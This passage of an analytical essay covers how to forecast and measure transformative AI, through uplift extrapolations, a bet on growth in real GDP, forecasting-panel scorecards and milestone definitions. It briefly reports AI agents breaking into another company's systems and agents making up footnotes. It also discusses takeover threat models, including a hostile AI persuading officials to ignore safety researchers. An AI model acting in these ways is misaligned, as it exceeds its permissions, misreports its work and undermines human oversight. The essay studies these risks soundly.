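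$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21\ \text{months}$$

That would be about May 2028. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. The starting figure matters far more, and estimates of it vary widely:

| Uplift today | Where the estimate comes from | Months until 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | 44 |
| 1.2 | High end of the same study | 33 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo | 21 |
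| 4 | Anthropic's survey of its staff | 13 |

METR thinks its numbers are too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. Their reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the earlier figure was a median among 30 heavy users and the later one was an average from a different survey.

This method gives a median of October 2027 in the group's full model, where growth speeds up. The 10th to 90th percentile range is November 2026 to May 2031, according to figures a reader quoted in the comments on the AI Futures Project site. Extrapolations from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue give similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence because the same few people chose the inputs to all three. The update acknowledges that they may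 have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views.

Another reader objected that a speedup doesn't show that the AI can work independently. If engineers are 20 times faster with AI but the AI can do nothing without them, the company still can't fire them. The algebra of the removal test supports this objection, because uplift is *B* divided by *H* and doesn't measure *A*. An uplift of 20 does lower the bar, because the company should then prefer to keep its AIs as soon as they can sustain more than 5% of the joint pace on their own, but someone still has to show that they can. The group replied that AI is taking over more and more of the work in a continuous transition, so uplift is a fair guide to how close it is to doing everything. That may well be right, but it is an assumption that uplift figures can't test.

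Since August, the group's forecasts have also been conditional on AI development going as fast as technically feasible. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026. If there is no Automated Coder by 2028, the forecasters and their critics could disagree about whether such pauses were the reason.

### Measuring dependence on people

OpenAI's definition is easier to check than parity, once someone with access to the company's logs sets a success rate and a limit on human help. Parity is closer to what matters, because it concerns whether progress still depends on people, but nobody can observe it directly. Forecasters therefore need proxies for parity that a company can measure. Researchers at Oxford and GovAI, an AI policy research centre, have proposed 14 metrics for the automation of AI research, according to Import AI.

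A reader of the April update suggested comparing what a company spends on AI with its payroll. At OpenAI, $600 a day comes to about $150,000 over a 250-day working year, which is within the range of American software engineers' salaries. The heaviest users' $7,000 a day comes to $1.75 million. An accountant could check such figures, but they are weak evidence of how much the company depends on AI. A farmer may spend more on machinery than on wages and still need people to bring in the harvest. AI spending also falls relative to payroll whenever AI gets cheaper.

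Knowing which work people still do would be more useful. OpenAI sorts its agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. High-level planning is still a minimal share of that output. If people still make nearly all the decisions, a lab without those people would probably lose direction or stop, however many hours its agents ran. The share of output is a crude measure of who makes the decisions, because an important decision may take only a sentence. It would be better to count how many projects agents chose and how many of those choices people overruled.

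A company could also run a small removal test. It would divide several similar research projects among agents alone, people without agents, and mixed teams. After a month, independent judges would compare the results. This would give rough values for *A*, *H* and *B*; no existing measure provides all three. The agents would need strict containment, because OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company's systems.

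Trials on small projects would probably overstate AI's ability. When Cotra scored her 2026 predictions in August of that year, AI was well ahead of them in mathematics but nowhere near able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. She noted that she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. A month-long project with a clear goal is easier for the same reason. Agents would probably pass such a trial well before they could run a whole laboratory, so a pass would be better evidence that parity is near than that AI has reached it.

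## Economic growth as the test of impact

Statisticians publish the size of the US economy every three months, which makes growth easier to check than whether AI can replace a company's researchers, since no company will fire them to find out. In August 2026, five people used those figures for a bet on transformative impact. The philosopher William MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet that US output per person will rise by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet that it won't. Output per person grew roughly 2% a year over the 20th century, according to Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, so a 15% increase would equal about seven years of normal growth.

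### Closing the loopholes

The bettors agreed their terms in public over two days and recorded them in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). Their measure is real gross domestic product (GDP) per capita, the value of everything a country produces, adjusted for inflation and divided by its population. They named the exact data series from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), so neither side can pick a more favourable measure later.

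MacAskill's side wins if the figure for any quarter is at least 15% above its previous peak, meaning the highest value in any quarter up to a year earlier. Moll posted this clause to rule out recoveries from a recession. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 and then returned to 100 within a year, it would have grown by 17.6% that year but only regained its earlier level.

| Path of real GDP per capita | Fastest growth in a year | Does it count? |
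|---|---|---|
| Falls from 100 to 85, then returns to 100 in a year | 17.6% | No |
| Falls from 100 to 85, then rises to 115 in a year | 35.3% | Yes |
| Rises 10% a year for five years, from 100 to 161 | 10% | No |
| Population falls by a seventh in a year, output stays the same | 16.7% | Yes |

The last row shows an unlikely loophole that the bettors left open. They closed a different one, about population. Each man posted the clause that protected his own side, and under MacAskill's, only human beings count toward the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. Without that clause, counting a hundred million AI "residents" could lower output per person and hide a boom.

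Although the title mentions AI, the terms don't require AI to cause the growth. The bettors therefore don't have to settle how much of the growth AI caused, a question economists still dispute for much smaller effects. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* reports estimates of the share of 2025 US growth directly due to AI investment that range from none to 92%, including one of 39%.

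BEA revises its figures, so the bettors also had to decide which release counts. If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, they will rely on BEA's third estimate for that quarter. Any higher figure settles the bet at once, so if BEA reported 15.6%, MacAskill's side would win even if BEA later cut the figure to 14%. If no quarter has qualified by the time BEA first publishes its estimate for the end of 2033, Moll and Ho win.

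A neutral arbiter, whom the bettors haven't chosen yet, will decide the bet if the result is ambiguous or if BEA abandons the series. Agreeing on the arbiter would be easier now, before anyone knows which side will need a favourable ruling. Apart from this gap, Howard's clairvoyant could settle the bet with little trouble.

### What odds of four to one reveal

MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000. Its stake is 20% of the $300,000 total, so the bet breaks even if the chance of the jump is 20%. Neither side gave 20% as its forecast, but MacAskill's side should think the chance is higher and Moll's side should think it is lower. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) takes Moll's side but regards the disagreement as genuine.

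The 20% figure assumes that a dollar is worth as much to the bettors in a boom as in ordinary times. They indexed the payments to consumer prices, which protects the winner from inflation. But if everyone becomes much richer, an extra dollar will matter less even if it buys the same amount. Let *w* be the value of a dollar in a boom compared with a dollar otherwise. The break-even probability is then:

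$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 4w}$$

If a dollar matters half as much to bettors in a boom, the dividing line moves from 20% to 33%. If it matters a quarter as much, the line moves to 50%. An observer who doesn't know how the bettors value money in a boom can't infer their beliefs from the odds.

The economist Bryan Caplan and Matthew Barnett, who expects AI to speed up growth enormously, tried to reduce this problem in an earlier bet. Under the terms in Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Barnett wins if world output exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak by 2043. Caplan would then owe him the value, by then, of $2,000 of shares in large US companies bought in July 2023. Caplan's reason for using shares was that $2,000 in cash would be a trivial sum if Barnett was right.

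Moll would pay MacAskill's winnings to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks. That money might do less good if it arrived after AI had transformed the economy. None of the bettors has put money aside, so the winners will have to trust the losers to pay. Ho alone could owe $200,000.

A worse problem with bets on catastrophe is that nobody can collect after the end of the world. Caplan's solution, in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, is for the optimist to pay first. Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 in 2017, and under the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017), Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI hasn't ended the world by 2030.

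This bet is hard to distinguish from a loan. In Econlib (2017), Caplan says he was mainly betting that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 would grow to $200 by 2030. A pessimist who can borrow more cheaply from a bank has no reason to accept such a bet, however frightened, so refusing it is weak evidence of what the pessimist believes.

### When GDP and prosperity part ways

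Even an exact figure for real GDP may be a poor measure of how much AI has improved people's lives. In a simplified economy that produces only consumer goods, real growth *g* is an average of the growth in each good's quantity, weighted by its share of spending:

$$g = \sum_i \sigma_i g_i$$

Here *σ*ᵢ is the share of spending that goes to good *i*, and *g*ᵢ is the growth in its quantity. If AI doubled the quantity of goods that make up 5% of spending and nothing else changed, the economy would grow by about 5%. To produce 15% growth in the same way, AI would have to double the quantity of goods that make up 15% of spending. If those goods then became so cheap that people spent a smaller share of their money on them, the next doubling would add less growth.

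Trammell, in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, also shows that a new product can make everyone better off without raising measured growth, as long as its quantity then grows no faster than average. Trammell concludes that self-replicating general-purpose robots could bring an explosion in prosperity without one in GDP, or the reverse.

Caplan and Holden Karnofsky allowed for misleading official statistics in another bet, which Caplan recorded in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. They would judge world output "conceptually, as opposed to officially", with Caplan deciding what was plausible. This lets them account for things that official statistics miss, but Karnofsky has to trust his opponent's judgement. MacAskill and Moll chose to use an official figure, which they would have to accept even if both thought it was misleading.

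### Danger before growth

Growth could also speed up too late to serve as a warning. In 2020, Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that forecasters should care most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but perhaps through different abilities and after different delays. Anyone who expects the two to arrive together needs to explain why.

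Kokotajlo gives several ways the danger could come before faster economic growth. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but a political faction might think it worth the price. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI secret and off the market. A hostile AI might only need to persuade officials to ignore a small group of safety researchers, which is probably quicker than building enough factories to speed up the world economy.

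Kokotajlo offers a historical analogy, though he admits it is far from perfect. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and he thinks it was already too late for other societies to do much about it. But world growth didn't pick up much until around 1850.

One objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can seize control, so some extra growth should come before a takeover. Kokotajlo replies that speeding up the world economy might require automating, say, 30% of human tasks. By then AI might also have the particular skills needed for a takeover.

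In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson, who studied explosive growth for Open Philanthropy, gives about a 15% chance that AI could disempower humanity before it adds $3 trillion a year to the world economy. He expects the economic gain to come first because automating about 6% of cognitive tasks would add that much, and he thinks AI will be able to do more than 60% of such tasks before it could take over.

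This is a good reply to the claim that danger could arrive with hardly any economic warning, but a weaker defence of a 15% growth threshold. $3 trillion is about 3% of world output, and it could build up over several years. AI might therefore have a visible effect on the economy, then become dangerous, and only later cause 15% growth. Yudkowsky raised much the same objection to a growth bet with Christiano.

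Kokotajlo thought the market value of leading AI companies would be a significantly better proxy than GDP. It already gives a strong signal. The economist Jason Furman calculates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that seven companies behind the AI buildout account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's launch. Their combined value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. But share prices reflect what investors expect, so they could collapse without any change in what AI can do.

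### Why ability might not bring growth

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a new ability will cause sudden growth. In a 2025 essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, they argue that an AI could cross any agreed threshold for AGI with little immediate effect on the economy. Companies would first have to turn it into useful products, train their staff and reorganise their work, and lawmakers would have to adapt the rules. These changes took decades for electricity, computers and the internet.

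Electricity shows why such changes take so long. Manufacturers had laid out their factories around a large central engine that drove the machines through belts. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) explains that electrification made a different kind of factory possible, but only if manufacturers were willing to redesign theirs.

Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that annual growth during the industrial revolution averaged less than 3%. It was remarkable because it continued for decades. The industrial revolution is the usual yardstick for transformative impact, yet it would have fallen far short of the terms of the 2026 bet. A 15% threshold detects only very fast transformations.

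Some barriers depend on what people will allow. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an AI that might outperform medical researchers if it could run large experiments on people. Nobody should allow this, and as long as nobody does, the AI can't do the whole job, however capable it is.

Ajeya Cotra accepts that the most cautious industries will be slow to adopt AI, but thinks that regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks will delay widespread adoption in the AI industry by no more than a couple of years once AI is capable enough. AI companies don't face the rules that hospitals do, they like new technology, and they could take over parts of the supply chain that were slow to automate.

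In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with Narayanan, Cotra worries that companies will use AI almost entirely to develop better AI. The outside world would then see only modest effects for a few years, followed by very large ones. Narayanan expects the effects outside AI companies to be gradual whatever happens inside them, partly because he thinks AI has to learn much of what it needs from use in real organisations.

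They did agree on some evidence that would count. Narayanan said his views would change substantially if AI companies were letting AI lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money. An auditor with access to the companies could check this years before it affected GDP.

Cotra's "couple of years" seems plausible for writing software and running experiments, but less so for building mines and power stations. In the debate with Cotra, Lee thought it would take 10 to 20 years to go from the first humanoid robot with all the necessary abilities to at least 100 million affordable ones.

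### Two kinds of takeoff

Davidson makes it easier to see where these people disagree by distinguishing a capabilities takeoff, which is how quickly AI's abilities improve around the time it reaches human level, from an impact takeoff, which is how quickly its effects grow. He guesses that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them, but that people will take about ten years to go from using it for 20% of tasks to using it for more than 95%. Besides the usual delays, he expects workers and firms to resist being replaced, and people to be cautious about handing decisions to machines.

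Suppose AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks in 2028 and all of them in 2031. Even if people started using it for the first 20% immediately, a ten-year rollout would last until 2038. Moll and Ho could win their bet in early 2034, three years after AI became able to do every cognitive task as well as a professional.

Davidson is not confident about the order. AI companies might keep their best systems for their own research, then release far better ones all at once. Superhuman AI might also persuade regulators to let people use it sooner. And if AI turned against people, its impact could rise abruptly, because human decisions about deployment would no longer limit it.

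According to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*, annual US growth reaches 15% only in the most extreme of three scenarios from Anthropic's economists. In that scenario, AI becomes more productive than people at most knowledge work, does nearly all of it without help, and creates almost no new knowledge tasks for people. AI also repeatedly improves itself, and businesses adopt it very quickly.

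In the middle scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, yet GDP that year is only 8.3% higher than it would have been without AI. A gain of that size spread over several years would not be enough for MacAskill's side to win. The scenarios are not forecasts, but they show how remarkable AI could become without causing 15% growth.

### Parity on paper

GDPval, OpenAI's test of economically valuable tasks, was a serious attempt to connect AI's abilities to the economy, and hundreds of experts helped build it. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reported in February that GPT-5.2 had matched the experts and that Claude Opus 4.6 had probably done better. AI's economic effects remained muted despite these results.

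Epoch points to a weakness that GDPval shares with METR's tasks, which is that designers choose clean tasks with a clear end because a test has to be quick and easy to run. To see how well AI agents handle messier tasks, an Epoch researcher gave them three from Epoch's own work and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each.

The agents had to rebuild an interactive website for a complex economic model, write an article from survey data, and copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. The first agent built an attractive site whose predictions were badly wrong. The second wrote an article with so many small errors that, even after about forty comments, the researcher would rather have started again. On the third task, one agent struggled to copy and paste, and another transferred the main text but made up the footnotes.

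The researcher thought there was an even chance that AI would be able to do each task by some point between late 2027 and early 2029, but didn't expect to lose the job by then. Once AI can write good interview questions, for example, the scarce skill becomes asking a good follow-up during the interview. This is weak evidence about the economy because it covers only one person's job and the agents of February 2026. But it shows how an AI could match professionals on separate tasks and still be unable to replace them.

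### What the economy shows so far

AI has already affected US GDP through spending on data centres and a stock market boom. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate the size of the effect by the third quarter of 2026. Spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imports, which don't add to US output. Furman estimates that the buildout raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or by about 0.6% together with the stock market boom, which encourages people to spend.

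These effects come from building AI and from optimism about it, so they would show up in GDP even if the data centres were never used for anything useful. Furman left out productivity gains from using AI, and called the signs of such gains "debatable and not large". He also warned that his results come from one model.

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, estimates that US productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade (The Decoder, *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*). He thinks the economy is moving along a "J-curve", in which measured productivity first falls while firms spend time and money reorganising around a new technology, then rises once that work brings results.

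The timing makes it doubtful that AI caused most of the increase. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that most of the pickup in productivity growth came before generative AI spread, though they still think AI will probably have large and lasting effects. Even if AI had caused the whole increase that Brynjolfsson describes, it would have added 1.3 percentage points to annual growth, less than a tenth of what MacAskill's side needs.

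Some of the costs have arrived before the benefits. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, notes that demand from AI companies has pushed up component prices, so consumers are now paying more for electronics.

### What a lag can prove

By November 2026, at least nine months after AI matched professionals on GDPval, its effect on productivity was still hard to see. This is evidence against the view that firms would turn such abilities into growth within months, but much weaker evidence about the abilities themselves. Someone who thinks diffusion takes ten years and someone who thinks GDPval overstates AI's abilities would both have predicted small effects by now, so we can't use the growth figures to choose between their views.

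A lag doesn't prove that growth is coming, either. Electricity eventually raised growth, but a technology that never does can look the same in its early years. Anyone who blames slow diffusion should therefore say how long they expect the lag to last. Otherwise they can give the same explanation every year, and no growth figure will count against it.

Adoption data can help before growth arrives. Carollo and colleagues find that most US firms still use AI lightly or not at all, which fits the view that diffusion is the bottleneck. If most firms had used AI heavily for five years and productivity still hadn't risen, that view would be much harder to believe, and the tests would look more misleading.

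The same problem will make the bet harder to interpret. A win for MacAskill's side would be strong evidence of a transformation, though people might still argue about its cause. A win for Moll's side could mean that AI stalled, that firms were slow to use it, that governments held it back, or that the economy grew by 10% a year but never reached 15%. Forecasters who also record dated predictions about AI's abilities and how many firms use it will have a better chance of telling these explanations apart in 2034.

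## How forecasting panels fared, and which of their questions could be scored

A handful of bettors can test only a few predictions, so learning whether people foresee AI's abilities better than its effects requires collecting forecasts on many questions and waiting for the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which works with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, has done this twice.

### The 2022 tournament

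FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people in 2022. About half were superforecasters, who have a record of forecasting world events unusually accurately, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first forecast alone, then debated the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and then joined mixed groups and forecast again. Most spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

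Three years later, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to do:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (contest mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
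| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' olympiad forecast was close to the 8% that Christiano gave in his bet with Yudkowsky. On the scale those two used, the experts beat the superforecasters by 1.9 bits on the olympiad and by about 6 bits in total across all four questions. The four results aren't independent, because anyone who expected language models to improve quickly would have done well on all of them. Trusting the experts 64 times as much as the superforecasters, which is what 6 bits literally means, would therefore be far too much.

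The two groups were almost equally accurate across all the questions. Experts had also been more optimistic about green technology, which made their forecasts there less accurate. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts forecast better on the AI questions and worse on the climate questions, so scoring either set alone would have given a misleading comparison of the two groups.

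Even on AI, experts don't always predict better than professional forecasters. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in 2021 in which professional forecasters predicted scores on MATH and MMLU. They underestimated the scores, and did so again in a follow-up contest for 2023. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), AI experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did.

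Individual participants in FRI's tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen. People who were accurate about the near term didn't share any particular view of long-term risks, so we can't use the results to decide whose forecast for 2100 to trust.

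### A panel that votes on some of its own answers

In June 2025 FRI began a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the first three rounds, which included 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Each round has five or six questions, which ask for a probability, a single number, or three numbers that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. FRI pays experts about $167 a survey, plus prizes for accuracy, so it needs to be able to defend the answers it scores forecasts against.

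One question is about the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that take mathematicians hours or days. Epoch AI, which runs the test, supplies the answer. If it publishes no credible figure, FRI will decide the answer with at least three outside experts. If Epoch changes the existing problems, FRI will pay for a test on the April 2025 version.

That last rule became important in June 2026, when an update addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If some of the old answers were wrong, a model that solves those problems correctly would lose marks on the 2025 version. The score that settles the forecast could therefore be well below the widely quoted one.

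The panel itself resolves some questions. One of these described three scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would then pick each as the closest match. The average expert answered 23% for "rapid" progress, and Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a forecaster who is certain that 23% of panelists will pick "rapid" should also answer 23%, even though they see almost no chance that most panelists will pick it. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that critics noticed the mistake and that FRI revised its report.

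### Todd's scoring

By the autumn of 2026, AI progress had outpaced many of the panel's forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AI and sits on the panel, compared 18 months of predictions with events. His conclusion fits his 2025 argument that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he also marked down his own forecasts.

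Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists expected. AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and by September 2026 it was at 94%. The median expert on the panel had expected 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public 50%. (Murphy and colleagues list the question's dates as the first days of 2026, 2028 and 2031, so FRI may never score Todd's figure for the end of 2026.)

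Todd blames the error partly on not knowing whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He often forecast a result between the old trend and the new one, but progress continued at the faster rate.

A question about METR's time horizons went out of date while people were still answering it. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long the best 80% horizon would be at the end of the year. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

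Superforecasters had also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. It had reached $100 billion by July. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by 12, so the size of the error will depend on December's revenue. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, thought in July that the two companies were on track for more than $200 billion, which is more than twice the forecast. Todd had guessed $225 billion for the leading companies, and thinks this may be the one forecast on which he was too optimistic.

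Forecasts of AI's effects on the wider economy did better. Todd and most other forecasters had expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

### Capability, revenue or impact?

A survey of 421 people by the website AI Digest makes it easier to compare errors, because the same people forecast several kinds of outcome for the same date, the end of 2025. They were not typical. Half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results. The last column here divides the change that the median respondent predicted by the change that occurred, so 100% is a perfect forecast and a lower number means the respondent expected too little:

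| Measure | Start | Forecast | Outcome | Predicted change as share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 44% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | about 890% |

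These forecasters predicted test scores well, but their forecasts were much too low for revenue and far too high for public concern. Some of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI estimates that with the right figure they would still have predicted no more than about $19 billion.

They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models' capabilities were. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for help with weapons such as biological ones. OpenAI raised all three ratings. A fourth question, about persuasion, became void when OpenAI removed the category.

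AI Digest's respondents were nearly exact on FrontierMath for 2025, while LEAP's experts expected progress on the same test to come years later than it did. The two groups held different beliefs about AI and were forecasting over different periods, so it is too simple to conclude that forecasters err most on capability. Their revenue forecasts were more consistently wrong. Even people who expected AI to transform the world within five years predicted only about half of the actual revenue.

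Revenue of $100 billion a year would show that customers find AI worth paying for, but not that AI has had a transformative impact. That amount is about 0.1% of world output, and customers could pay that much for tools that don't change the economic growth rate.

The successful forecasts about GDP deserve less credit than they seem to. Large economies rarely change much within 18 months, so "no large effect yet" was a safe prediction, like the no-change rule that did well in the 2022 tournament. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania grants that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, but asks where the growth and job losses are. His question is a fair challenge to anyone who predicted these effects for 2026, but it doesn't test forecasts for 2035.

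The panel seems to regard capability and impact as loosely connected. FRI asked the same people in 2025 and again nine months later to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. AI improved much faster than expected between the two surveys, but the experts' average rating rose only from 7.86 to 8.06.

### Milestones that nobody can score yet

In the survey of April and May 2026, FRI also asked about AGI, which it defined as an AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The comparison is with human performance in 2025. The AI must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

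The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, but both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which each group thought was 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050. The experts also gave a 75% chance of arrival by 2065 if AGI comes this century, which implies about 60% without the assumption. Interpolation between 2050 and 2065 puts the 50% date around 2057, seven years later than the experts' stated median. This estimate is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers.

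Nobody is likely to test an AI in every office occupation against records of how well people did the work in 2025, and even GDPval covers only 44 occupations. FRI therefore counts AGI as existing when more than half of LEAP's panelists agree that it does. Howard's clairvoyant could look up such a vote, so the question passes the clarity test. But forecasters are then predicting their colleagues' opinion, and the panel could agree years after the capability arrives, or before it does. FRI has promised to run the panel for at least three years from 2025, so it is unclear who would be voting in 2050.

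A "Nobel-level discovery", a milestone from Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), would be even harder to judge. In surveys that August, 91% of the Anthropic staff who responded expected AI to be capable of such a discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do.

The Nobel committee is the obvious judge, but it often waits decades to reward a discovery, and it gives no prize for mathematics, where AI has had its greatest successes. A lenient judge might say that AI has already passed, because in 2024 two Google DeepMind researchers shared the chemistry prize for an AI that predicts protein shapes. A strict judge would reply that people designed that system for one purpose and that those people received the prize. If staff had the strict meaning in mind and the public the lenient one, or the reverse, the gap of 52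 percentage points does not measure a disagreement about AI.

The 91% figure is the share of people who expect the discovery, not the probability that it will happen. Each of them might think it 55% likely or 99% likely, so even if everyone agreed in 2030 on whether it had happened, the survey would not show who had forecast it well.

### Why the settled questions can mislead

A question that asks whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve yes as soon as the event happens, but it can't resolve no until the deadline. Suppose forecasters give each of 100 events a 20% chance of happening by 2035, and they are exactly right, so 20 will happen. By 2027, perhaps four have happened. If someone scores only the resolved questions then, all four will have resolved yes, and the forecasters will look far too cautious even though their probabilities were right.

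The tournament's olympiad question had this flaw because it asked for the year of the first gold medal. If AI had failed in 2025, the question would still be open, and the superforecasters would have earned no credit for their doubts. Todd's comparison has the same flaw, because in October he could already mark a revenue forecast of $90 billion as too low, but he can't mark one of $225 billion as too high until the year ends. The flaw can't explain the miss on FrontierMath, where a score of 94% is so far above the forecasts that waiting for the deadline would make no difference.

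A different selection of forecasts leads to the opposite conclusion. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI, and counts only one of five settled forecasts as correct, the prediction of an olympiad gold. The failures include claims that AI would write 90% of code and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. People who make loud predictions tend to choose near dates, so the site collects forecasts that were likely to fail. It also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss. Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, because much of what they promised within six months arrived within 6 to 18 months.

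The subject of a question also affects when it resolves. Test scores are available within days of a model's release, and researchers build tests that current AI fails but future models might pass, so the early results mostly concern rising scores. Questions about harm or prosperity often run to 2040 or 2050. For instance, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts and superforecasters give more than a 50% chance that AI will cause a disaster by the middle of the century. Impact questions may also be more likely to prove unusable. LEAP's analysis excluded a question about how much teaching time schoolchildren would spend with AI tools because too many people had misread it.

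More resolved questions won't remove this bias if they are all short-term. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts, in which forecasts generally matched how often events happened. But the forecasts were made hours to years ahead, so the result is little evidence of accuracy over decades.

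FRI has written some impact questions that resolve sooner. In one, forecasters predict how much the number of jobs in 16 named occupations, from lawyers to electricians to childcare workers, will have changed by January 2028 and January 2031. Official employment figures can resolve it, although they won't show whether AI caused the change.

The next questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Others concern the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of US GDP that comes from software and information services. These will test the same forecasters on economic change over eight years, a period long enough to make "no change" a much riskier answer than it was for 2026.

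## Writing a milestone: a worked specification

Suppose a forecasting panel wants to date the moment when "AI can do a week of machine-learning research on its own". People could already argue about whether this has happened. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and rented processors for its experiments. The papers' own authors then graded the results.

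The agents did all the engineering, and one repaired rented machines that kept crashing. But they dropped their best ideas after small, weak experiments, and the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Whether that counts as a week of research may depend on whether the reader cares about engineering or findings. "On its own" is just as vague, because people had fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing.

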